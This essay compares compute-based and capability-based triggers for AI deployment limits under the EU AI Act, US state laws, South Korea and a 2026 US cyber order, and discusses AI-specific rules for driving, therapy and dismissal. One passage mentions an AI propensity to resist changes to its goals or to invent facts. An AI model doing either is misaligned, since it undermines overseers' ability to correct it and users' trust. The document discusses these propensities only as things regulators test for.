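# Should limits on AI deployment follow measured capability, or compute and architecture?

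## What can a limit on AI deployment be tied to?

Deployment is the stage at which people start to use a trained AI system. Governments and AI companies set limits on it that range from reporting duties to outright bans, and whoever writes a limit has to decide which systems it covers. They can base that decision on how much computation went into training a system or on what the system can do when tested. They can also base it on the system's design, its purpose or the size of the company behind it.

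These methods often give different results for the same system. Should a limit depend on a system's measured ability at the task that causes concern, or on its training compute and architecture, which are easier to observe but are only proxies for that ability? More broadly, when does belonging to a category, including the category "AI", justify a limit at all?

### Ways of deploying a model

A model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of its network, and a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. Who holds the weights matters a great deal when limiting deployment.

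In internal use, only the company that built the model works with it, for instance to write its own software. The company may then give access to selected partners, such as a few security firms. The public usually gets access through the company's servers. Users send requests through a chatbot, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, and the weights stay on the servers. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run them. Meta did this in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

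A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, other people can run copies on their own machines and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall every copy.

Legal definitions do not follow these four forms exactly. Many duties under the EU's 2024 AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of this, including an API, a public download, a physical copy and installation on a customer's own machines. The list includes internal use only if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. However capable it is, a model that a laboratory uses purely for its own research would therefore seem not to count as placed on the market.

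### Kinds of limit

The most severe limit is a ban. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice under the AI Act, commit to releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as needed, and add safeguards before continuing.

A delay works like a temporary ban on release that lasts until the developer has finished its tests or made its safeguards work. Even a simple duty to test takes some time to meet. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the evaluations it covers.

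Under vetted access, only approved users can use the model, and the developer may approve more as it learns how people use it. Required safeguards leave access open but restrict what users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Duties to test and report are the least restrictive of these limits. A company that learns its model will cross the AI Act's compute threshold has two weeks to notify the authorities, and the notification does not itself stop the release.

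Some of these limits are promises and others are law, though the two overlap. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding duties. The European Commission says it can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting a recall and fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Five features that can trigger a limit

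Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties.

A rule can instead depend on architecture, training method or, more loosely, the type of model. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program doesn't qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it doesn't produce these outputs. A speech-transcription model of the same scale meets both conditions but is still excluded if transcribing is all it can do well. In that case, an observed lack of ability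 overrides compute and output type.

Measured capability is what a system achieves in tests of a particular task. Signatories of the European Commission's code define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A tier for cyberattacks might begin at the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The company would then test whether its model can do this.

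When the harm comes from the setting in which an AI system is used, it makes sense to tie the limit to intended use. For bias in hiring, education and public services, for example, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the rules should depend on the type of application. Compute is a poor test here because a small program that ranks job applicants can discriminate as badly as a large one.

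A limit can also depend on the developer's size. Small and medium-sized companies that sign the European Commission's code are allowed to give less detail in their reports on a model. Although a company's size is a fair guide to how much paperwork it can afford, it is a poor guide to what its model can do.

### How developers count training compute

Compute in this sense is the total number of operations performed, which people often confuse with the speed of a computer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would be needed to reach 10^25 operations in a week.

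Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a count based on hardware has to allow for idle capacity. The European Commission uses this formula:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

One of its examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip has a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and runs at 50% of that peak, the training took about 10^23 FLOP.

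The other method needs no record of the hardware. For a standard language model, the approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The training procedure then uses about four more operations per parameter to work backwards through the network and calculate how to correct the parameters.

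Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which puts the model above the EU line of 10^25 and below the line of 10^26 that US state laws use. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. That gives a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 here, which is still between the two lines.

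Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, a small model can have a higher compute figure than a larger one. The European Commission lists a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the 10^23 threshold. Another model on its list has 3.8 billion parameters, about six times as many, but falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

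Architecture also affects estimates of training compute. Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so estimates usually count only the parameters active for each token, as *UberWeb* (2026) does for open models. A mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, is therefore estimated to use a tenth of the training compute of a dense model with the same total size and training data.

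There is less agreement about which computation to include. The Llama figure covers pre-training, the long first run on a large body of text. For its systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. Developers need not count safety tests, failed experiments, or the original training of a stronger model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one (distillation).

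Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be a heavy burden. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

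Neither version includes inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer requests. For a system with very many users, inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is something a system can do, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, while a propensity is something it tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals. The European Commission's code lists the two separately because either can occur without the other. For example, a model may be able to write an effective computer virus but almost always refuse to, while a model with no dangerous skills may still make up legal citations.

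Capability and propensity also call for different tests. To measure a capability, testers try to draw out the model's best performance, and the code says they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Refusals get in the way of such a test, but they are part of what testers want to observe when they measure propensity. In a propensity test, a tester who pushes the model too hard will no longer see its normal behaviour.

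Risk is the likely harm, given who can use the system, what they want, which safeguards are in place and how well the possible victims can defend themselves. The same capability can therefore carry very different risks. Suppose a model is very good at finding software flaws. If fifty vetted security teams have access to it, they will probably fix more flaws than anyone exploits. If the developer publishes the weights, criminals can use the model too, and may exploit flaws before the owners of vulnerable systems have fixed them.

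EU practice separates capability from risk when a company contests the presumption that its model carries systemic risk. The company may succeed with evidence that the model is less capable than the leading ones, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for taking a model out of the systemic-risk category. Safeguards count later, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

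Compute is only indirectly related to risk. According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute goes with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation has exceptions, and these add up over the three steps. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but favour compute thresholds for some purposes.

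### Scrutiny and restriction

Whether a crude feature is good enough depends on what happens to the systems it picks out. Suppose 100 models cross some line and five of them are dangerous. If the rule requires developers to notify a regulator and run tests, the developers of the other 95 lose some time and money. If the rule bans the models, the public loses 95 harmless products. The rule is equally over-inclusive in both cases, but the mistake does far more harm in the second.

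A dangerous model that falls below the line, however, may go unnoticed until it causes harm. That is a reason to set a line for scrutiny fairly low and accept many false alarms. A line for restriction needs more precision, and Heim and Koessler add that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. They propose using compute as a first filter to decide which models get a closer look, and evaluations of capability and risk to decide which safeguards a model needs. As a precedent, they cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level.

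A few measures fall between scrutiny and restriction because they have to start before anyone can test the finished model. One is protection against theft, since a thief could copy the weights during training. Heim and Koessler would allow compute alone to trigger such precautions, provided the developer may drop them if later tests show the model did not need them.

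## Which rules in force use compute, and which use capability?

Most of the rules adopted so far use training compute to select models, then require developers to report, test or publish something. The EU, three US states and South Korea all do this. The clearest capability trigger is in a US executive order of June 2026, which concerns only the ability to carry out cyberattacks and is voluntary for developers. Among these rules, only EU law lets an authority ask a company to take a model off the market, and that power does not depend on the model's training compute.

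| Rule | Trigger | What it requires | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Ability to do a wide range of tasks; 10^23 FLOP plus certain output types as an indicator | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Not automatically; the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Capabilities level with the most advanced models, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP; or designation by the Commission | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | As above |
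| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework and model reports, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Safety framework, disclosure, incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Safety framework, disclosure, incident reports | No |
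| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, for its safety duties | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring | No approval needed before release |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Score on a classified test of cyber capability | Nothing compulsory; developers may offer the government early access | No; the order rules out licensing |

### From compute to systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act treats compute as evidence of capability. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely as other companies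 build on the model.

This standard is relative, since Article 3 names no task a model must be able to do. If all the leading developers' models improved greatly next year, today's best models would no longer match the most advanced, although they could do as much harm as before. And if all the leading models were harmless, some would still count as having high-impact capabilities. By contrast, a tier that begins where a model can break into a well-defended network without help does not change as other models improve.

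Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by suitable technical methods that include benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations meets the first condition, unless the company can show otherwise. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act entered into force.

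The compute threshold is therefore fixed, while the standard it represents changes as models improve. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open-weight models when Meta released it in 2024. Its training compute is above the threshold and won't change, so the presumption still applies to it, however far newer models have surpassed it.

For now, 10^25 FLOP is the only numerical test in Article 51, but the Commission has the power to add benchmarks, so a model could in principle qualify directly on its scores. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published, proposes a way to do this. The method applies principal components analysis, a statistical technique for finding the main patterns in a large table of numbers, to existing models' scores on varied benchmarks. Models that do well on mathematics tests tend to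 do well on programming and reading tests too, so one or a few combined scores can capture most of the differences between models. A regulator could then compare a new model's combined score with those of the leading models, whatever its training compute.

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider (the company that places it on the market under its own name) must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties also apply to open-source models. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk line may be exempt from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities.

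Besides the 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models, the Commission has a compute threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so hardly any company that adapts a model will reach the threshold, even if its changes make the model much better at a dangerous task.

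Both of these lines come from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself.

### Contesting the presumption

The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start as soon as a provider learns that its model will exceed the compute threshold, so a company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may have to give notice before the model exists. Under Article 52, the company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk.

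The burden of proof is on the provider. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its actual or expected capabilities. If two models score equally poorly on benchmarks, the provider of one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have an easier case than the provider of one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

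The timing also favours the Commission. If it accepts the company's arguments, the extra duties end when it tells the company its decision. If it rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A company that ignores the duties while it waits is therefore taking a risk, even if it expects to win.

The European Commission can apply the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP by designating it. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and Recital 111 gives examples, including the size and quality of the model's training data, its number of users, its types of input and output, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission also mentions evaluations of the model's capabilities.

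Designation is therefore broader than a capability test. Suppose hundreds of millions of people use a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP through other companies' products. The Commission could designate it because of its reach, even if several rival models were more capable. A provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and must give new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

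Rebuttal removes models that the compute threshold wrongly includes, and designation adds models that it wrongly leaves out. Someone has to start each procedure, though. A company has every reason to contest a classification it doesn't want, but the maker of a capable model below 10^25 FLOP has little reason to draw attention to it unless the maker already recognises that the model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission and its scientific panel may therefore have to find such models themselves.

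### Pressure to change the 10^25 figure

The drafters expected the figure to go out of date. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so through a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without reopening the whole law, and could either change the number or add further thresholds.

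*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. He sees a conflict between keeping up with the technology and giving companies rules they can plan around. A developer may choose the size of a training run a year ahead, and a change to the threshold in the meantime could alter its legal duties after it has spent the money.

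LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from early 2026 that lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. It also reports that the Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk down its list. If the Commission keeps to that order, it will revise the threshold before it develops the broader criteria.

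The 10^25 figure is under review, but it is still in the version of Article 51 consolidated to 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began.

### What the Commission can enforce

Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For a model of Llama 3.1's age, the duties will become enforceable three years after its release.

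Article 93 of the Act bears most directly on release. Under it, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk across the EU. Before making a request, it may open a formal dialogue with the provider, and it can make any promises the provider offers legally binding.

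Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains no compute figure, so the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model whether it was trained with more or less than 10^25 FLOP. Compute can bring a model to the Commission's attention, but the Commission must judge that model separately before restricting it.

Such judgements require staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 just before enforcement began. If tens of models are above the compute threshold, a unit of that size cannot examine each one closely and will have to choose among them. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the new powers, says regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most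 capable models. In practice, that would mean applying a capability test to the models that the compute test has already selected.

Companies can choose how to show that they comply. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code of practice. X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

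### The 10^26 line in the United States and South Korea

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 figure into US policy. The order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the threshold no longer applies at the federal level, but state lawmakers adopted it.

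California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly usable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. In California, compute and revenue therefore determine which companies must write a framework, and those companies set their own capability thresholds. The state has no veto over a release, but it can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework. A company that has promised to hold back a model above a certain capability level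 could therefore face a fine for releasing it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. It also covered models that developers distilled by training them on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed the $100 million minimum and the distillation clause.

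These changes have opposite effects on the law's coverage. At exactly 10^26 operations, $100 million is $1 per 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, the original law would no longer have covered models just above 10^26 operations, but the amended law still does. Removing the distillation clause narrows the law, because a small model trained from a frontier model can itself use far fewer than 10^26 operations. New York's rule is now simpler and depends more on compute.

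Illinois has followed with SB 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The paper considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On that view, an approximate trigger is tolerable because developers must disclose what they do but can choose their own methods.

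South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers many uses of AI but applies some safety duties only to very large models. A decree under the act sets the threshold for these duties at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to sell it in the EU has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. The same model falls below the threshold in the other four jurisdictions.

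### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no compute figure. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials.

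The term "covered frontier model" is easy to confuse with California's "frontier model", which is defined by training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that is exceptionally good at breaking into networks could meet the order's definition but not California's, while a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that is poor at hacking would meet only California's. The order's test is also narrow. A model would not be covered solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon, however much help it could give.

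The order describes a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners. If a company planned to give a group of security firms access on 1 November, for example, the government could start using the model on 2 October. The general public might wait much longer, because the 30 days come before a limited release.

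Early access is partly meant to help defenders. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to obtain for government agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. Designating a model can therefore increase its use among defenders as well as delay its wider release.

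Earlier drafts reportedly set a 90-day window. The cut to 30 days was a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation, according to an analysis on the legal commentary site Mondaq. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance before a company develops or releases a model, so it gives the government no power to block even a model that far exceeds the threshold.

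A developer can estimate the FLOP of a planned training run in advance to see whether it will cross a compute threshold. This trigger's threshold is classified, so the developer has to submit the model to find out whether it crosses it. Keeping the tests secret stops developers from tuning a model to the questions, but it also stops independent researchers from checking whether the tests measure the right thing. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

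The agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework remained voluntary, and talks on next steps were under way.

### Do compute triggers limit release?

A developer that crosses any of the compute thresholds in the table has to notify, test, document or publish, but can release the model without waiting for an authority's approval. This matches Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter.

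The duties can still hold up a release. A provider of a systemic-risk model in the EU has to reduce the risks it finds, so it might break the law if it found risks and released the model without acting on them. The result of the assessment would then be the reason for holding the model back, and compute would only determine whether the provider had to carry out an assessment.

New York's 2025 bill, the toughest of the compute-based texts, worked the same way. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Compute and cost determined which models the prohibition could apply to, but banning one would have required a judgement about the harm it might do.

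The agreement between these laws is weaker evidence that 10^26 is the right threshold, or that disclosure is the right consequence, than it would be if the states had decided independently. State lawmakers used a number that was already in the 2023 federal order, and New York rewrote its act to resemble California's.

Governments have not generally paired compute tests with light duties and capability tests with strict ones. The US order has the most direct capability test in the table and the weakest legal force. Its practical effect may be greater than its legal force implies, because a developer that declines to take part risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Mondaq analysis suggests that taking part may become nearly compulsory in practice, and the 30-day window would then work as a short delay before release.

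## When is being an AI, or one kind of AI, a relevant difference?

The EU, US and South Korean rules on powerful models apply only to AI. They don't cover a security firm whose staff can break into a well-defended network. Criminal law governs how the staff use that skill, but nobody has to test them before they start work. Anyone who defends this difference in treatment has to point to something about AI models, besides the skill itself, that makes the skill more dangerous or harder to control.

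That demand rests on the principle that like cases should be treated alike. For deployment, this means that if two candidates for a task, whether people or AI systems, are alike in everything that bears on the reason for a limit, the limit should apply to both or neither. Equally skilled candidates may still be treated differently, because skill may be only one of the things that matter. For example, the police can keep an excellent driver off the road if he has no insurance.

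One way to check a rule about a category is to imagine an AI that lacks the feature that prompted the rule and a person who has it. If the reason for the rule applies to the person but not to the AI, the feature matters and the category is a proxy for it. The case for using a proxy weakens once someone can measure the feature directly.

### Defining a rule by the source of the risk

Lawyers reached a similar view while trying to define AI. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to decide what a regulation covers. Many definitions include any system that pursues goals, so they cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Definitions that require a system to achieve its goals leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, although that failure is the reason to regulate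 it. Most definitions are also vague because they compare AI with human intelligence, which nobody has defined precisely either.

Schuett would start from the risk and look for its causes in how a system works, what people use it for and what it can do. None of these is enough alone. For example, industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects but pose very different risks. He therefore recommends combining several elements, as in a rule for police facial recognition systems trained on labelled examples.

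That rule is much narrower than one for "AI", but the like-cases principle raises a doubt about its last element. If the police used a system built by another method and it misidentified just as many innocent people, they would be doing the same harm, and it would be odd to exempt them.

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, are more sceptical of definitions. They argue that even experts have no decent definition of robots or AI, and that laws meant for one thing have ended up covering others. Some laws may already classify people as robots. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, Casey and Lemley want courts to decide case by case, using six criteria about how the thing functions. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and expect to replace it soon. For cars, they would write "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" instead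 of defining what counts as a robot.

Courts already cope with vague terms, but Schuett replies that "AI" is one of the vaguest, and that leaving it to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Courts also usually rule after something has gone wrong. That may be acceptable when the damage can be repaired, but a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know beforehand which rules apply, because it cannot take the weights back.

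### Driving

Driverless taxis offer the best comparison, since people and software do the same job in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers at 3.77, so its own rate is 82% lower.

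These rates work out to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected for human drivers. If the crashes are independent, a count of 182 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 157 to 210. If we also treat the human figure as exact, the reduction is between 79% and 85%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the count is about three, compared with an expected 58. That is a 95% reduction, but the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%, because there were so few crashes.

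Chance therefore cannot explain the gap, though a poor benchmark for human drivers might explain some of it. Waymo builds the benchmark from police records and mileage data, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

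The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found a similar gap in a smaller dataset of 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

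Some critics say these studies compare new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. They may be partly right about the cause, but a city deciding whether to allow the taxis is judging the whole vehicle, and a pedestrian benefits equally whether the braking system or the driving software prevented the crash. People also don't have to match the average driver to get a licence, and many licensed drivers are worse than average.

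So it would be hard to justify banning driverless taxis from the streets where Waymo collected these data just because no person is driving, but easier to justify banning them in blizzards. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) reports Waymo's own warnings that it hardly ever snows in these cities and that the comparison does not adjust for time of day. Waymo also has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, considers the present system for collecting crash data too weak to monitor a large expansion.

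Infobae reports that some large US cities are reluctant to admit Waymo because they fear traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs. A city can measure blocked streets and limit them for any taxi operator. The concern about jobs is different, because job losses would probably grow as the cars improved.

### Psychotherapy

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

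The Act excludes unlicensed people as well as software, but a person can study, pass the examinations and get a licence. An AI system cannot qualify, however well it performs in a trial, because the Act defines a licensed professional as an individual. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. The last exemption could arguably cover a general chatbot that comforts a depressed user, but it could not cover a chatbot that clinicians designed and tested as therapy.

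Illinois prohibited AI therapy both to protect patients from unqualified products and to protect the jobs of mental health workers, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a statement from IDFPR, the state department that licenses professions. Only the first reason depends on how well the AI performs.

The best-known evidence on performance comes from Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a control group without access. The 106 users had four weeks of prompts and unlimited access, then four weeks when they could still start conversations but got no prompts. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen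 by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% in the eating-disorder group.

These percentages measure how much users changed. The chatbot's effect is their improvement minus the control group's, because people often join a trial when they feel especially bad and would have improved somewhat anyway. The researchers called the results comparable to ordinary outpatient therapy, but that comparison relies on other studies because no group in the trial saw a human therapist. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (2026), a review of the field, calls for larger trials that compare chatbots with an active treatment.

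The trial also did not test Therabot working alone, because staff checked conversations and stood ready to step in if a user was suicidal or the chatbot responded badly. Heinz concluded that no generative AI system was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that did compare AI with people, though on a smaller part of therapy. The researchers enrolled 263 adults in a trial of an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Some received written feedback from AI and others from human therapists, most of them final-year psychology students. The researchers told half of each group the truth about who wrote the feedback and misled the rest, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of beliefs about it. One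 further group took the course without feedback, and another went on a waiting list.

Social anxiety fell in both feedback groups. After treatment, the AI group scored 1.15 points worse than the human-feedback group on a 68-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The researchers had planned to count AI feedback as no worse than human feedback if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points. They could not, partly because the trial stopped well short of its planned 480 participants. People who got feedback also did not do detectably better than those who took the course alone, so the similar scores might mean that AI and human feedback work equally well, or that neither adds much.

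A psychologist checked every AI message before it went out, so this trial provides little evidence about unsupervised AI either. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) pooled results from other studies. It found a modest benefit of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62) across ten studies of depression, and practically none across eight studies of anxiety.

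This evidence supports a rule, perhaps a strict one, that a clinician must supervise AI therapy. It gives much less support to the Illinois rule, which would also bar a supervised chatbot from talking to patients, even if later trials showed that it worked as well as a therapist.

### Dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. It forbids employers from relying solely on an "automated decision system" to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies primarily on such a system (the law does not define "primarily"), a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other evidence, such as witness interviews or the worker's personnel file. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), the employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot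 corroborate or finds misleading.
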